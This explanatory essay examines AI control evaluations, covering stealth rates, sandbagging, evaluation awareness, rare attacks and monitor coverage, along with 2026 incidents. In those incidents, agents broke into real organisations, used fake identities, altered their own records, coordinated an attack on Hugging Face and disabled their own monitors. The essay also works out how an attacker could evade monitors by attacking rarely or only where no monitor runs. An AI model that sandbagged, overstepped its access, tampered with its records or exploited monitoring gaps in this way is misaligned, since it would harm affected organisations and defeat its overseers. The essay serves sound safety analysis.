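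A new model also has no record of ordinary use. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. When a company first gives a new model access to its systems, it can rely only on tests, and those tests used a weaker attacker unless the company has already run them on the new model.

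## Can a model spoil the test by holding back?

The strength of an attack depends on the model's skill, the red team's preparation, and whether the model tries. Suppose the agent on the invented web server repairs the configuration file and leaves the password alone. The testers record a failed attack and the stealth rate falls, but the failure has four possible explanations.

| Reason for the weak attack | The agent on the server | Danger in real use |
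|---|---|---|
| Inability | Can't get the password out unnoticed | Low, until a more capable model replaces it |
| Refusal | Could try, but won't play the part | Unknown, because a model with its own motive might not refuse |
| Poor elicitation | Could do it with better instructions or tools | Higher than the score suggests |
| Sandbagging | Can do it and fails on purpose | Possibly much higher than the score suggests |

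In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes sandbagging as intentional and selective underperformance by a model that can tell it is in a pre-release test, so a model that performs equally badly everywhere isn't sandbagging. A model might sandbag to avoid the scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for control evaluations. A hostile model would benefit if its developer trusted the monitor, so it would have a reason to attack badly when told to attack. An obedient model would attack as well as it could. The stealth rate is therefore most accurate for obedient models, which operators have the least reason to fear. The success rate of a full-strength attack is an upper bound on the chance of undetected harm, but testers never see such an attack from a sandbagging model.

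### Refusing to play the attacker

Refusal is the easiest of the four to detect, because testers can read the trajectories and count how often the agent attempted the side task. In May, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 attempted it in about 33% of SHADE-Arena trajectories at maximum effort and refused more often than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which attempted it in about 90%. All three looked harmless, with stealth rates of just over 1% for Opus 4.8 and near zero for the other two, but for different reasons. Opus 4.8 mostly didn't attempt the side task, while Opus 4.6 nearly always did but mentioned it in about 99% of its reasoning records, which the monitor could read.

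Dividing the success rate by the attempt rate roughly corrects for holding back. If Opus 4.8 succeeded unnoticed in slightly more than 1% of all trajectories and attempted the theft in 33% of them, it succeeded unnoticed in 3–4% of its attempts. The correction assumes that the attacks it declined would have succeeded unnoticed as often as the ones it made.

A developer can also train the reluctance away. Anthropic trained a copy of Opus 4.8 on the model's own successful covert attempts from a different set of tasks, then tested the copy on SHADE-Arena. The last column below is the stealth rate divided by the completion rate.

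| Extended reasoning | Training | Side tasks completed | Stealth rate | Completed tasks the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Before | 15% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Off | After | 41% | 4.7% | 11% |
| On | Before | 20% | 1.3% | 7% |
| On | After | 52% | 2.5% | 5% |

The trained copy completed more than twice as many side tasks, but its stealth rate barely rose, and neither increase was statistically significant. The monitor caught most of the extra thefts. This result is much better evidence for the monitor than the original 1%, because it shows that a more willing Opus 4.8 would still have been bad at hiding. It isn't conclusive, because a model learns from such training only what its own attempts contain. If Opus 4.8 had kept its best methods out of every attempt, the copy couldn't have learned them.

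Fewer refusals may also explain part of the rise in Mythos Preview's stealth rate between April and September. Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.8, attempted the side task less often than the older models, and a search for prompts with high stealth rates also filters out prompts that the model refuses. Anthropic published no attempt rates in September, so readers can't check whether refusals fell.

### Poor elicitation

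Testers can check whether poor elicitation caused a low score by keeping the model the same and changing its instructions or tools. If the score jumps, the earlier one was too low.

Mythos 5.2 stopped early on some ordinary tasks, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users"). It stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated coding tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Later tests showed that changing the instructions and the software that manages the agent could reduce the early stops, which suggests a more mundane cause than deliberate avoidance of AI research. An agent with the same habit would get a low stealth rate in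 a control evaluation because it gave up on the theft too soon.

If a model scores better after its instructions are changed, it could do more than it first did, but the better score doesn't show why it had done less. Firmer instructions might also overcome a refusal or get a sandbagging model to try harder. Testers can infer that a model is unable to do better only when better prompts, better tools and training have all failed to raise its score, and they can never be sure that they have tried everything.

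A developer can also hold a model back. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* describes limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5, without telling users, during its first two days in June 2026. The limits affected requests about building advanced language models, which made up about 0.03% of traffic. An outside group testing the model's skill at this work through the ordinary product could have mistaken the company's limits for the model's own.

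### Looking for sandbagging

Sandbagging is the hardest of the four to establish, because a competent sandbagger would try to fail believably. Anthropic mainly checks for it by having a language model look for signs in transcripts. For the September card, Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from automated chemical and biological tests of a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and 300 from cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. The grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One transcript scored higher than 2 for general strangeness, but the model had only produced garbled text. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

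Two earlier audits had similar results. In May, Anthropic checked 780 transcripts from AI research and biology tests, and a researcher read the five that the grader had flagged. Four showed a helpful-only model struggling with conflicting demands in the task, and the fifth again contained garbled output. In February, Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.6.

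If a grader finds no sandbagging in 500 transcripts, the true rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. With 300 transcripts, the limit is about 1%. These limits cover only sandbagging that the grader would recognise.

More importantly, the September transcripts came from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, not from SHADE-Arena or LinuxArena. A model could try its best on biology questions and still hold back on sabotage, where a high score would lead the developer to distrust it or strengthen the monitor. The audit therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging in the stealth rates reported in the same card.

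Anthropic could run the same audit on the sabotage tests, but it would probably reveal less. The red team has told the agent to hide its intentions, so the agent's failure to mention sandbagging is only weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. Under its best SHADE-Arena prompt, Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning for a grader to read. The record also looks much the same whether an agent abandons the theft because the monitor might notice or because it wants to look harmless.

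Another check compares snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. It doesn't depend on the model stating its intentions. If a model began to hold back partway through training, a later snapshot would do worse than an earlier one on the same task. In February, Anthropic compared snapshots of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks. It looked for any task where an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score beat a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score, meaning that a fairly poor run by the earlier snapshot was better than a fairly good run by the later one.

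Eight tasks met that test. The later snapshots had refused more often on three of them, and a helpful-only version scored well on those. Anthropic had mundane explanations for three others, such as a score already close to the maximum. It could not clearly explain the last two, although a quick investigation suggested harmless variation. The company acknowledged that this assessment could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never put it into words, but thought current models were unlikely to sandbag this way consistently without sometimes revealing it. The comparison would also miss a model that had held back since the first snapshot.

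Comparing a model's scores across settings can help show whether it is holding back. With extended reasoning off, Opus 4.6 had a SHADE-Arena stealth rate of 16%, below the 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 26% of Opus 4.5. Anthropic said this was not due to refusal and "almost certainly" not due to sandbagging, because the model scored highly in other settings, such as 46% when it had a hidden place to plan. Mowshowitz found the drop suspicious and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained its confidence. The high scores are a reasonable basis for that confidence, since a model that wanted to look harmless would gain little by holding back in one setting while succeeding nearly half the time in another. The argument would be weaker for a model that scored low in every setting.

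### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It most undermines tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in real use.

Anthropic measured this effect on Opus 4.6 by damping patterns of internal activity linked to being tested. In a broad audit of the model's conduct, damping one of these patterns moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research. Damping also made no significant difference on two sets of biology questions, which is some evidence that the model wasn't holding back on them.

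In the blackmail scenario, damping almost eliminated the model's written remarks about being tested, but a tool for reading its internal activity still found fairly frequent signs of awareness. Counting written remarks therefore understates evaluation awareness. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The problem may be growing, since Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

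A control evaluation suffers less from this because the testers aren't trying to catch the model off guard. They have already told it to steal the password and warned it about the monitor. If it guesses that the server is fake, it can still attack as well as it can, and the guess might even make it more willing to attack. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model complied even though it seemed to believe that the environment was fake and that the test was about refusal.

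But test awareness still matters. A model has to recognise tests to underperform only on them, so a model that recognises them more reliably has more opportunity to sandbag. A model that thinks the testers are grading it on refusal may also refuse in order to pass, which lowers the completion rate.

Suspecting a test can also distort the honest trajectories. An agent with only the main task may work more tidily if it suspects a test, and the monitor will then raise fewer false alarms than it would in real work. A monitor that is itself a language model may also recognise the artificial server. It might then expect an attack and check more carefully than it would in ordinary use, when nearly everything it reads is honest. Anthropic's cards include no measurements of either effect, but both would make the safeguards look better than they are.

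### Attacking very rarely

A model could avoid detection in testing without recognising the test if it attacked too rarely for an attack to show up. Anthropic has tested whether models can take a harmless action, such as using a variable called "foo", 1% of the time. The test comes from *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026), which found that some models could act less than once in 10,000 times when asked to, but that none could work out the best rate and keep to it without help.

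Anthropic takes 4,000 samples in each setting, so a model that hit the 1% target exactly would act 40 times. In May, when Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 some help with randomness, it acted 11 times in one setting and 18 in another. In September, none of the models Anthropic tested acted in any of the three settings where they had to find their own randomness, even though the prompts in one setting varied naturally and gave them something to base a random choice on.

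If the true rate in one of those settings had been 1%, the chance of seeing no actions in 4,000 samples would have been practically nil, so the models clearly missed the target. But a result of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which 4,000 samples would contain no actions 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^4,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.075%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of samples. At a rate of 0.075%, a model with ten million opportunities would act about 7,500 times. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

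| True rate | Chance of no actions in 4,000 samples | Expected actions in ten million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically nil | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10,000 |
| 0.075% | 5% | 7,500 |
| 0.01% | 67% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 96% | 100 |

Pooling the three settings gives 12,000 samples and lowers the limit to 0.025%, or about 2,500 actions in ten million opportunities, but only if the model's rate is the same in all three. Lowering the limit to one expected action in ten million opportunities would take about 30 million samples in which the model never takes such an action, which is more than ordinary testing could plausibly provide.

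Anthropic puts more weight on whether a model would think of this strategy and be able to carry it out without help, which none of the models did. That is a fair reading of how they failed, since they seem to have been unable to make a random choice at all. But the same four explanations apply to a low score here. In the settings with help, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.8 often reconsidered when its own method selected the rare action, and sometimes reversed the decision. This looks like a quirk, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate, but a model failing on purpose could leave a similar record.

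A patient attacker doesn't need random numbers if it can recognise a good moment to act. Anthropic admitted in the Opus 4.6 card that the model was "clearly under-elicited" in its February test of that ability, and that Anthropic had no alternative test readily available. By April, Anthropic was running the low-rate test, which covers whether a model can act at a chosen rate but not whether it can judge when to act.

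Mowshowitz recommends assuming that future models will have this ability, and being very sceptical when a model fails such a test, because the model benefits from failing. His scepticism goes further than the evidence for Opus 4.6 supports, since Anthropic attributed the low score to poor elicitation and found no sign of sandbagging. Whether the cause is sandbagging or poor elicitation hardly matters for planning safeguards, because in either case the low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

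## Do the tests resemble what agents have done uninstructed?

A control evaluation can't show what a model would do if nobody told it to attack, however hard the model tries in the test. The evidence on that comes from agents that have done harm uninstructed, and several organisations disclosed such cases in 2026.

### Instructed and uninstructed actions

In their guidance of October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) call such a case a control incident if the agent's actions are significant and compromise the operator's policies or controls. The policies can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never thought to forbid it. The agencies' full term is "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the wording to an executive order that has US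 agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

According to National Law Review, a cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both. The agencies' examples of control incidents go beyond hacking to include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and exploiting a weakness that someone created by mistake. An attack that achieves nothing can still count as a control incident, because the definition depends on whether the agent compromised a control, but a stealth rate includes only completed harm.

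When the agent steals the password from the invented web server, that isn't a control incident, because it was ordered to. But suppose the second computer, meant to receive the password, was switched off, and the agent broke into a real company's machine to have somewhere to send it. The break-in would be an incident, even during a control evaluation, because nobody ordered it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objects that the definition leaves out harm caused by prompt injection. The distinction between instructed and uninstructed harm is useful for interpreting safety tests, though it may not matter to a company whose records an agent has altered. Control evaluations estimate how often an attack succeeds undetected. Uninstructed incidents are evidence of how likely an attack is, and they show what an attack looks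 like when the agent chooses it.

### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of the runs, a Claude model got onto the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Each model had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were also told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

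The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, when it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

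The largest incident happened at OpenAI, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the outline.

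These reports are a poor basis for estimating a general rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, and ten in 122 is about 8%, but the difference is probably due more to the conditions than to the models, because AISI gave its agents open internet access and a hard task. The runs in AISI's exercise also weren't independent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and most of the behaviour came from one agent's sustained effort, parts of which later agents reused.

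Some of the incidents share a cause. An OpenAI model also reached a real website from an environment run by Irregular, the partner in Anthropic's cases. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to the same fault in a single test scenario, so they show only one way for a test environment to fail.

### The incidents and the tests compared

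| | Control evaluation | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Orders to do harm | Finishing the exercise | Finishing the exercise | Getting a passing score |
| Agents | One | One per run | Several, some reusing others' work | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 attacking |
| Concealment | Ordered | None found | Fake identities and edited activity | Altered parts of their own records |
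| Duration | One attempt | Roughly 10–34 hours per run | July 25–28, across several runs | Several days |
| Monitoring | Scores every trajectory | Not live | General security alerts | Apparently none |

The biggest difference is motive. A control evaluation gives the agent a harmful goal separate from its main task. In the incidents, the investigators found no such goal, and the agents did harm because it seemed to help with the task they already had. In the invented web server example, the equivalent would be an agent that couldn't finish the repair and broke into the hosting company's systems to get the permissions it lacked.

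Many of the agents also couldn't, or believed they couldn't, complete their tasks as given. In OpenAI's test, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible by mistake. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its remit, and two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when the model couldn't reach its fictional target. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so a blocked task isn't the whole explanation. Control evaluations mostly leave out blocked tasks because their designers try to make both the main task and the side task achievable.

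Anthropic has since built a test with this condition, an exercise that cannot be solved within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On LinuxArena, however, Mythos 5.1 had a higher stealth rate than Mythos 5 when both used extended reasoning. An operator who looked only at stealth rates would worry more about Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5 was much more likely to do harm in the exercise without being told to. Neither result predicts how the models would behave in real work. The two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

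### Did the models know?

The attacker in a control evaluation knows that it is supposed to do harm. It is harder to establish whether the models in the incidents understood that they were harming real organisations. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The one model that stopped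 by itself, an unreleased research model, may have done so by chance, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of its transcript.

Biased reasoning also misled some monitors. Anthropic tested whether several of its newer safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one set of monitors that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. On SHADE-Arena, by contrast, visible reasoning normally helps the monitor. A control evaluation with a deliberate attacker may never test a monitor against a model whose biased reasoning has led it to conclude that it is doing no harm.

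### Concealment and company

The tests are harsher than the incidents in one respect related to concealment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, so there was plenty for a monitor to detect if it interpreted the situation correctly. AISI's agent hid its intentions mainly from people outside the exercise. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

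The agents at OpenAI went further. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to change the record of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Researchers who measure a stealth rate usually assume that the monitor reads an accurate trajectory. If the agent can change the trajectory, the monitor may give a sensible verdict based on a false record.

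Well-hidden incidents are also likely to be missing from the record, because people can report only what they find. Anthropic's large search reduced this problem for one type of harm by looking first for signs of an internet connection, whether or not the behaviour looked suspicious. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts picked out by this first stage, about 2% of the total. The first stage could have missed harm that didn't involve the internet.

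Of all the cases, the Hugging Face attack fits the assumption of a single agent least well. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others risked their own scores on experiments so that the group could learn from them. The agents achieved some results together that none could have achieved alone. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, so a monitor that scored each trajectory separately might have recognised the individual misconduct but missed the scale of the operation.

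In a smaller form of cooperation, one of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Control evaluations normally start each attempt from a fresh copy of the machine, which would prevent such cooperation inside the test environment but wouldn't erase anything an agent had left on a public website.

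### Routine work and absent monitors

The incidents support the basic premise of a control evaluation, that an agent may do serious harm while carrying out a job its operator gave it. Anthropic's and AISI's cases are weaker support than they appear, though, because those agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of it outside testing. But in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine internal coding jobs, behaviour it couldn't yet satisfactorily explain, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

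A stealth rate describes a monitor that is running. If the monitor is off for a fraction u of attacks, and its absence doesn't change how well the agent performs, then

rate of undetected success = (1 − u) × stealth rate + u × completion rate.

The specially trained copy of Claude Opus 4.8 completed 52% of its side tasks on SHADE-Arena with extended reasoning on, and its stealth rate was 2.5%. With the monitor off for one attack in ten, the rate of undetected success would be

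0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 52% = 7.5%,

or three times the published figure. For Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena without extended reasoning, the same outage would raise the rate only from 22% to about 25%. Outages do the most damage where the monitor is good and the attacker is capable. They are worse still if the agent causes them, because it can then attack while the monitor is off.

Live monitoring was missing in several of the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that watching its test logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and a general security alert exposed them on July 28. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said the system in that case "appears to have been unmonitored".

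Stealth rates are also less useful to an operator when detection is delayed. The published tests count an attack as caught if the monitor flags its trajectory, even if the monitor reads it only after the agent has finished, when the password would already have been stolen. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and the two organisations it had reached by the time of its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. Testers could measure the effect of delay by reporting how many attacks the monitor flagged before the harm was complete.

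### Containing the test itself

All three organisations were running tests when the incidents happened. A control evaluation carries the same risk, and possibly more, because the agent is explicitly told to do harm.

The US agencies advise operators to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend single-use machines, a short list of permitted network destinations behind a monitored gateway, and logs that the agent can't reach. Operators should already have a shutdown policy in place in case a monitor fails or is tampered with, The Vanguard USA reports. After an incident, they should check every layer before restarting and confirm that the new controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the trajectory.

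For the invented web server, the testers should try to reach the internet from inside the container before the agent does. They should make sure the second computer works, so that the agent has no reason to look for another destination. They should also check that no real company owns the fictional company's name, because the fictional target in one of Anthropic's incidents shared its name with a real website.

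The testers also need a second monitor, because the one under test can't guard the environment when the purpose of the test is to find out what it misses. The second monitor can watch for any attempt to leave the permitted machines and stop the run immediately, without affecting the suspicion score. The testers should then report how many runs it stopped, since leaving those runs out of the count could change the stealth rate.

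They should also record which configuration each run used. An SC Media commentary argues that customers of testing firms need to be able to find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests. Anthropic's experience supports this, because its first search missed transcripts from a set of runs that also turned out to have had internet access, including the January incident.

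Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and now intends to require staff to justify such access each time. Telling the agent exactly which systems it may touch distorts a control evaluation less than a propensity test, because the agent already has orders to attack and the testers can hide both the list and the side task from the monitor. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this kind would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the company's own incidents. But such a statement is still only an instruction, and AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

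## How much can a risk judgement rest on these results?

After the test, somebody has to decide whether the agent may work on real servers. The owner of the hypothetical web server wants to know how likely an agent is to steal a password over the coming year. A stealth rate covers much less, because it describes single attempts made while a monitor is running.

### From one attempt to a year of work

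To judge risk from a stealth rate, an operator also needs to know how much of the agent's work the monitor reads, how many attempts the agent will make, how much harm it will have done by the time an alarm is raised, and how staff will respond. A typical test makes an assumption about each of these, and any of those assumptions can be wrong.

| Link | In the test | How it can fail in deployment |
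|---|---|---|
| Stealth rate | Comes from one attacker on one set of tasks | A better-prepared attacker, or work in which theft is easier to hide |
| Share of activity monitored | All of it | Some agents run without the monitor |
| Number of attempts | Each one counts separately | One agent, or many copies of it, can keep trying |
| Response to an alarm | Every flag counts as a catch | A reviewer dismisses the flag or reads it late |
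| Harm before the response | A flagged theft counts as a failure | The password is already gone |

Anthropic made much the same point in its company-wide *Risk Report* of February 2026. It would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their output. If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, it would consider such sabotage highly plausible. The likelihood would then depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely the company monitored them.

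### One success or several

On LinuxArena with extended reasoning, Mythos 5.1 had a stealth rate of about 13%. If attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row all succeed unnoticed is

0.13^3 = 0.0022, or about 0.2%.

If failure never stops the attacker, the chance of at least one unnoticed success in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 = 0.75, or about 75%.

| Attempts | All succeed unnoticed | At least one succeeds unnoticed |
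|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 50% |
| 10 | practically nil | 75% |
| 20 | practically nil | 94% |

The relevant column depends on the harm. An agent that skims a little from the payroll every month has to escape notice every month, so the middle column applies and 13% is reassuring. That figure is not at all reassuring if the agent wants the database password, because it needs to succeed only once and the right-hand column applies.

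The effect of an error in the stealth rate also grows with repeated attempts, up to a point. If a better-prepared attacker could achieve a stealth rate of 26%, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 95%.

A company whose agents do a million jobs a year should expect ten attempts even if they attack in only one job out of 100,000.

Real attempts are probably not independent. Suppose the 13% is an average over tasks, with the theft always succeeding on 13% of them and never on the rest. An agent that always gets the same task then has a 13% chance of success however often it tries. An agent that gets a new task at random each time still has a 75% chance over ten attempts. If the agent can recognise the easy tasks, it can wait for one and succeed at the first attempt. Stealth successes on SHADE-Arena did cluster in a few tasks, so this last case deserves some attention.

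### After the first alarm

The 75% assumes that nobody ever acts on a flag. To see how much the response matters, suppose that 100 attempts divide as follows:

- 13 steal the password unnoticed.
- 27 steal it, but the monitor flags them.
- 33 fail, and the monitor flags them.
- 27 fail without attracting attention.

Only the 13 comes from a real test. If staff shut out every copy of the agent at the first flag, the chance that it ever steals the password unnoticed is 13 / (13 + 60), or about 18%. Weaker responses give worse results:

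| Response to flags | Chance of an unnoticed theft |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent out at the first flag | 18% |
| Staff recognise two flags in three as real | 25% |
| Staff act five attempts after the first flag | 59% |
| Nobody acts, and the agent makes ten attempts | 75% |

The monitor, the attacker and the stealth rate are identical in all four rows, so the whole difference comes from how staff respond.

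Even the first row leaves out the 27 flagged thefts, which still happen if the monitor reads a trajectory only after the agent has finished. The chance that the password leaves the company before staff shut the agent out is then

(13 + 27) / (13 + 60) = 55%.

A late alarm may still be useful if a password is stolen, because staff can change it before anyone uses it, but they can't do much once somebody has copied a customer database. For this kind of reason, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats, its argument is a chain much like the one above. It argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of those would fall where the company monitors, and that the company would notice at least one and could then limit the damage. Repetition helps the company here, because each further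 attempt is another chance to catch the model.

That argument is strongest when the attacker makes many clumsy attempts. It is weaker when the attacker rarely attacks, and weaker still when a single success is enough to cause the harm.

### Work that nobody monitors

The calculations so far assume that the monitor reads everything. Without it, the agent's chance of an unnoticed theft is its completion rate, 40% in the example, and no attempt can lead staff to shut it out. Assuming again that staff act at the first flag:

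| Share of attempts monitored | Chance of an unnoticed theft |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 50% | 47% |

These figures assume that the agent can't tell which jobs the monitor reads. If it can, it will attack only in the others, where no flag will stop it. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed more than 99% of the time. An operator who monitors 95% of jobs may therefore be worse off than one who monitors 50%, if the first operator's agent knows which jobs are unmonitored and the second's doesn't.

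According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says one weakness of its August report is that models may understand their oversight better than its researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in monitoring. A control evaluation with a monitor on every trajectory can't show whether models have this understanding. Testers could find out by leaving the monitor off in some runs, giving the agent the documents it would see at work, and checking whether it attacks more often when the monitor is off.

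Companies don't always know how much activity their safeguards cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. Those classifiers are separate from the monitors on Anthropic's agents, but an operator who multiplies a stealth rate by an assumed coverage of 100% should still check first that the monitor was running.

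### How Anthropic used an 18% result

Anthropic has been publishing judgements of this kind since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope.

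The clearest use of a stealth rate is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Its main argument is that the model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. The argument has three parts: models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to acquire such goals, the company's alignment assessment found no sign of them, and Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

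On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 had a stealth rate of 18% when the monitor could read its extended reasoning and 16% with extended reasoning off. Anthropic inferred from the 18% rate that a model with similar ability and a genuine hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

On a single attempt, that doesn't follow. The other 82% of attempts include any that failed without attracting attention, so the chance of getting caught could be well below 82%, and even 82% is hardly overwhelming. Repetition has to do the rest of the work. A model that pursued its goal consistently would make many attempts, and if the monitor flagged only 40% of them, the chance of escaping every flag in ten attempts would be

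0.6^10 = 0.6%.

On this reading, the inference is reasonable for the persistent attacker Anthropic had in mind. But it doesn't apply to a model that attacks rarely, and Anthropic's February test of well-timed attacks had produced no usable result.

Anthropic said that the 18% on SHADE-Arena was not strong evidence, partly because there was no human baseline or other basis for a clear threshold of concern. It made only a light effort to elicit the model's ability, revising prompts somewhat but not training the model specifically for the attack. The monitor read everything in the test, but monitors don't always do so in deployment. Anthropic believed that it monitored enough settings to catch a model whose ability wasn't dramatically greater than the tests indicated.

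It also argued that the test could realistically have revealed concerning abilities and didn't. This is the right kind of argument, since a test that a model can't fail is worthless as evidence. But without a threshold, nobody can say which score would have counted as a failure. The same document quotes the Opus 4.6 system card, where Anthropic called the model's improvement at covert side tasks "concerning", though not enough to undermine its other conclusions. Readers can't tell whether a score of 30% or 50% would have been enough. If a developer names the threshold before running the test, the result is much more persuasive, because the developer can't then adjust its standard to fit the score.

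The conclusion rested on more than the 18%. Anthropic also pointed to ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, as a sign that Opus 4.6 wasn't reliable enough to keep a secret across many tests. Anthropic had rehearsed its audits on models that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone identified the odd behaviour in seven out of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which Anthropic thinks is one way a model could cause a catastrophe.

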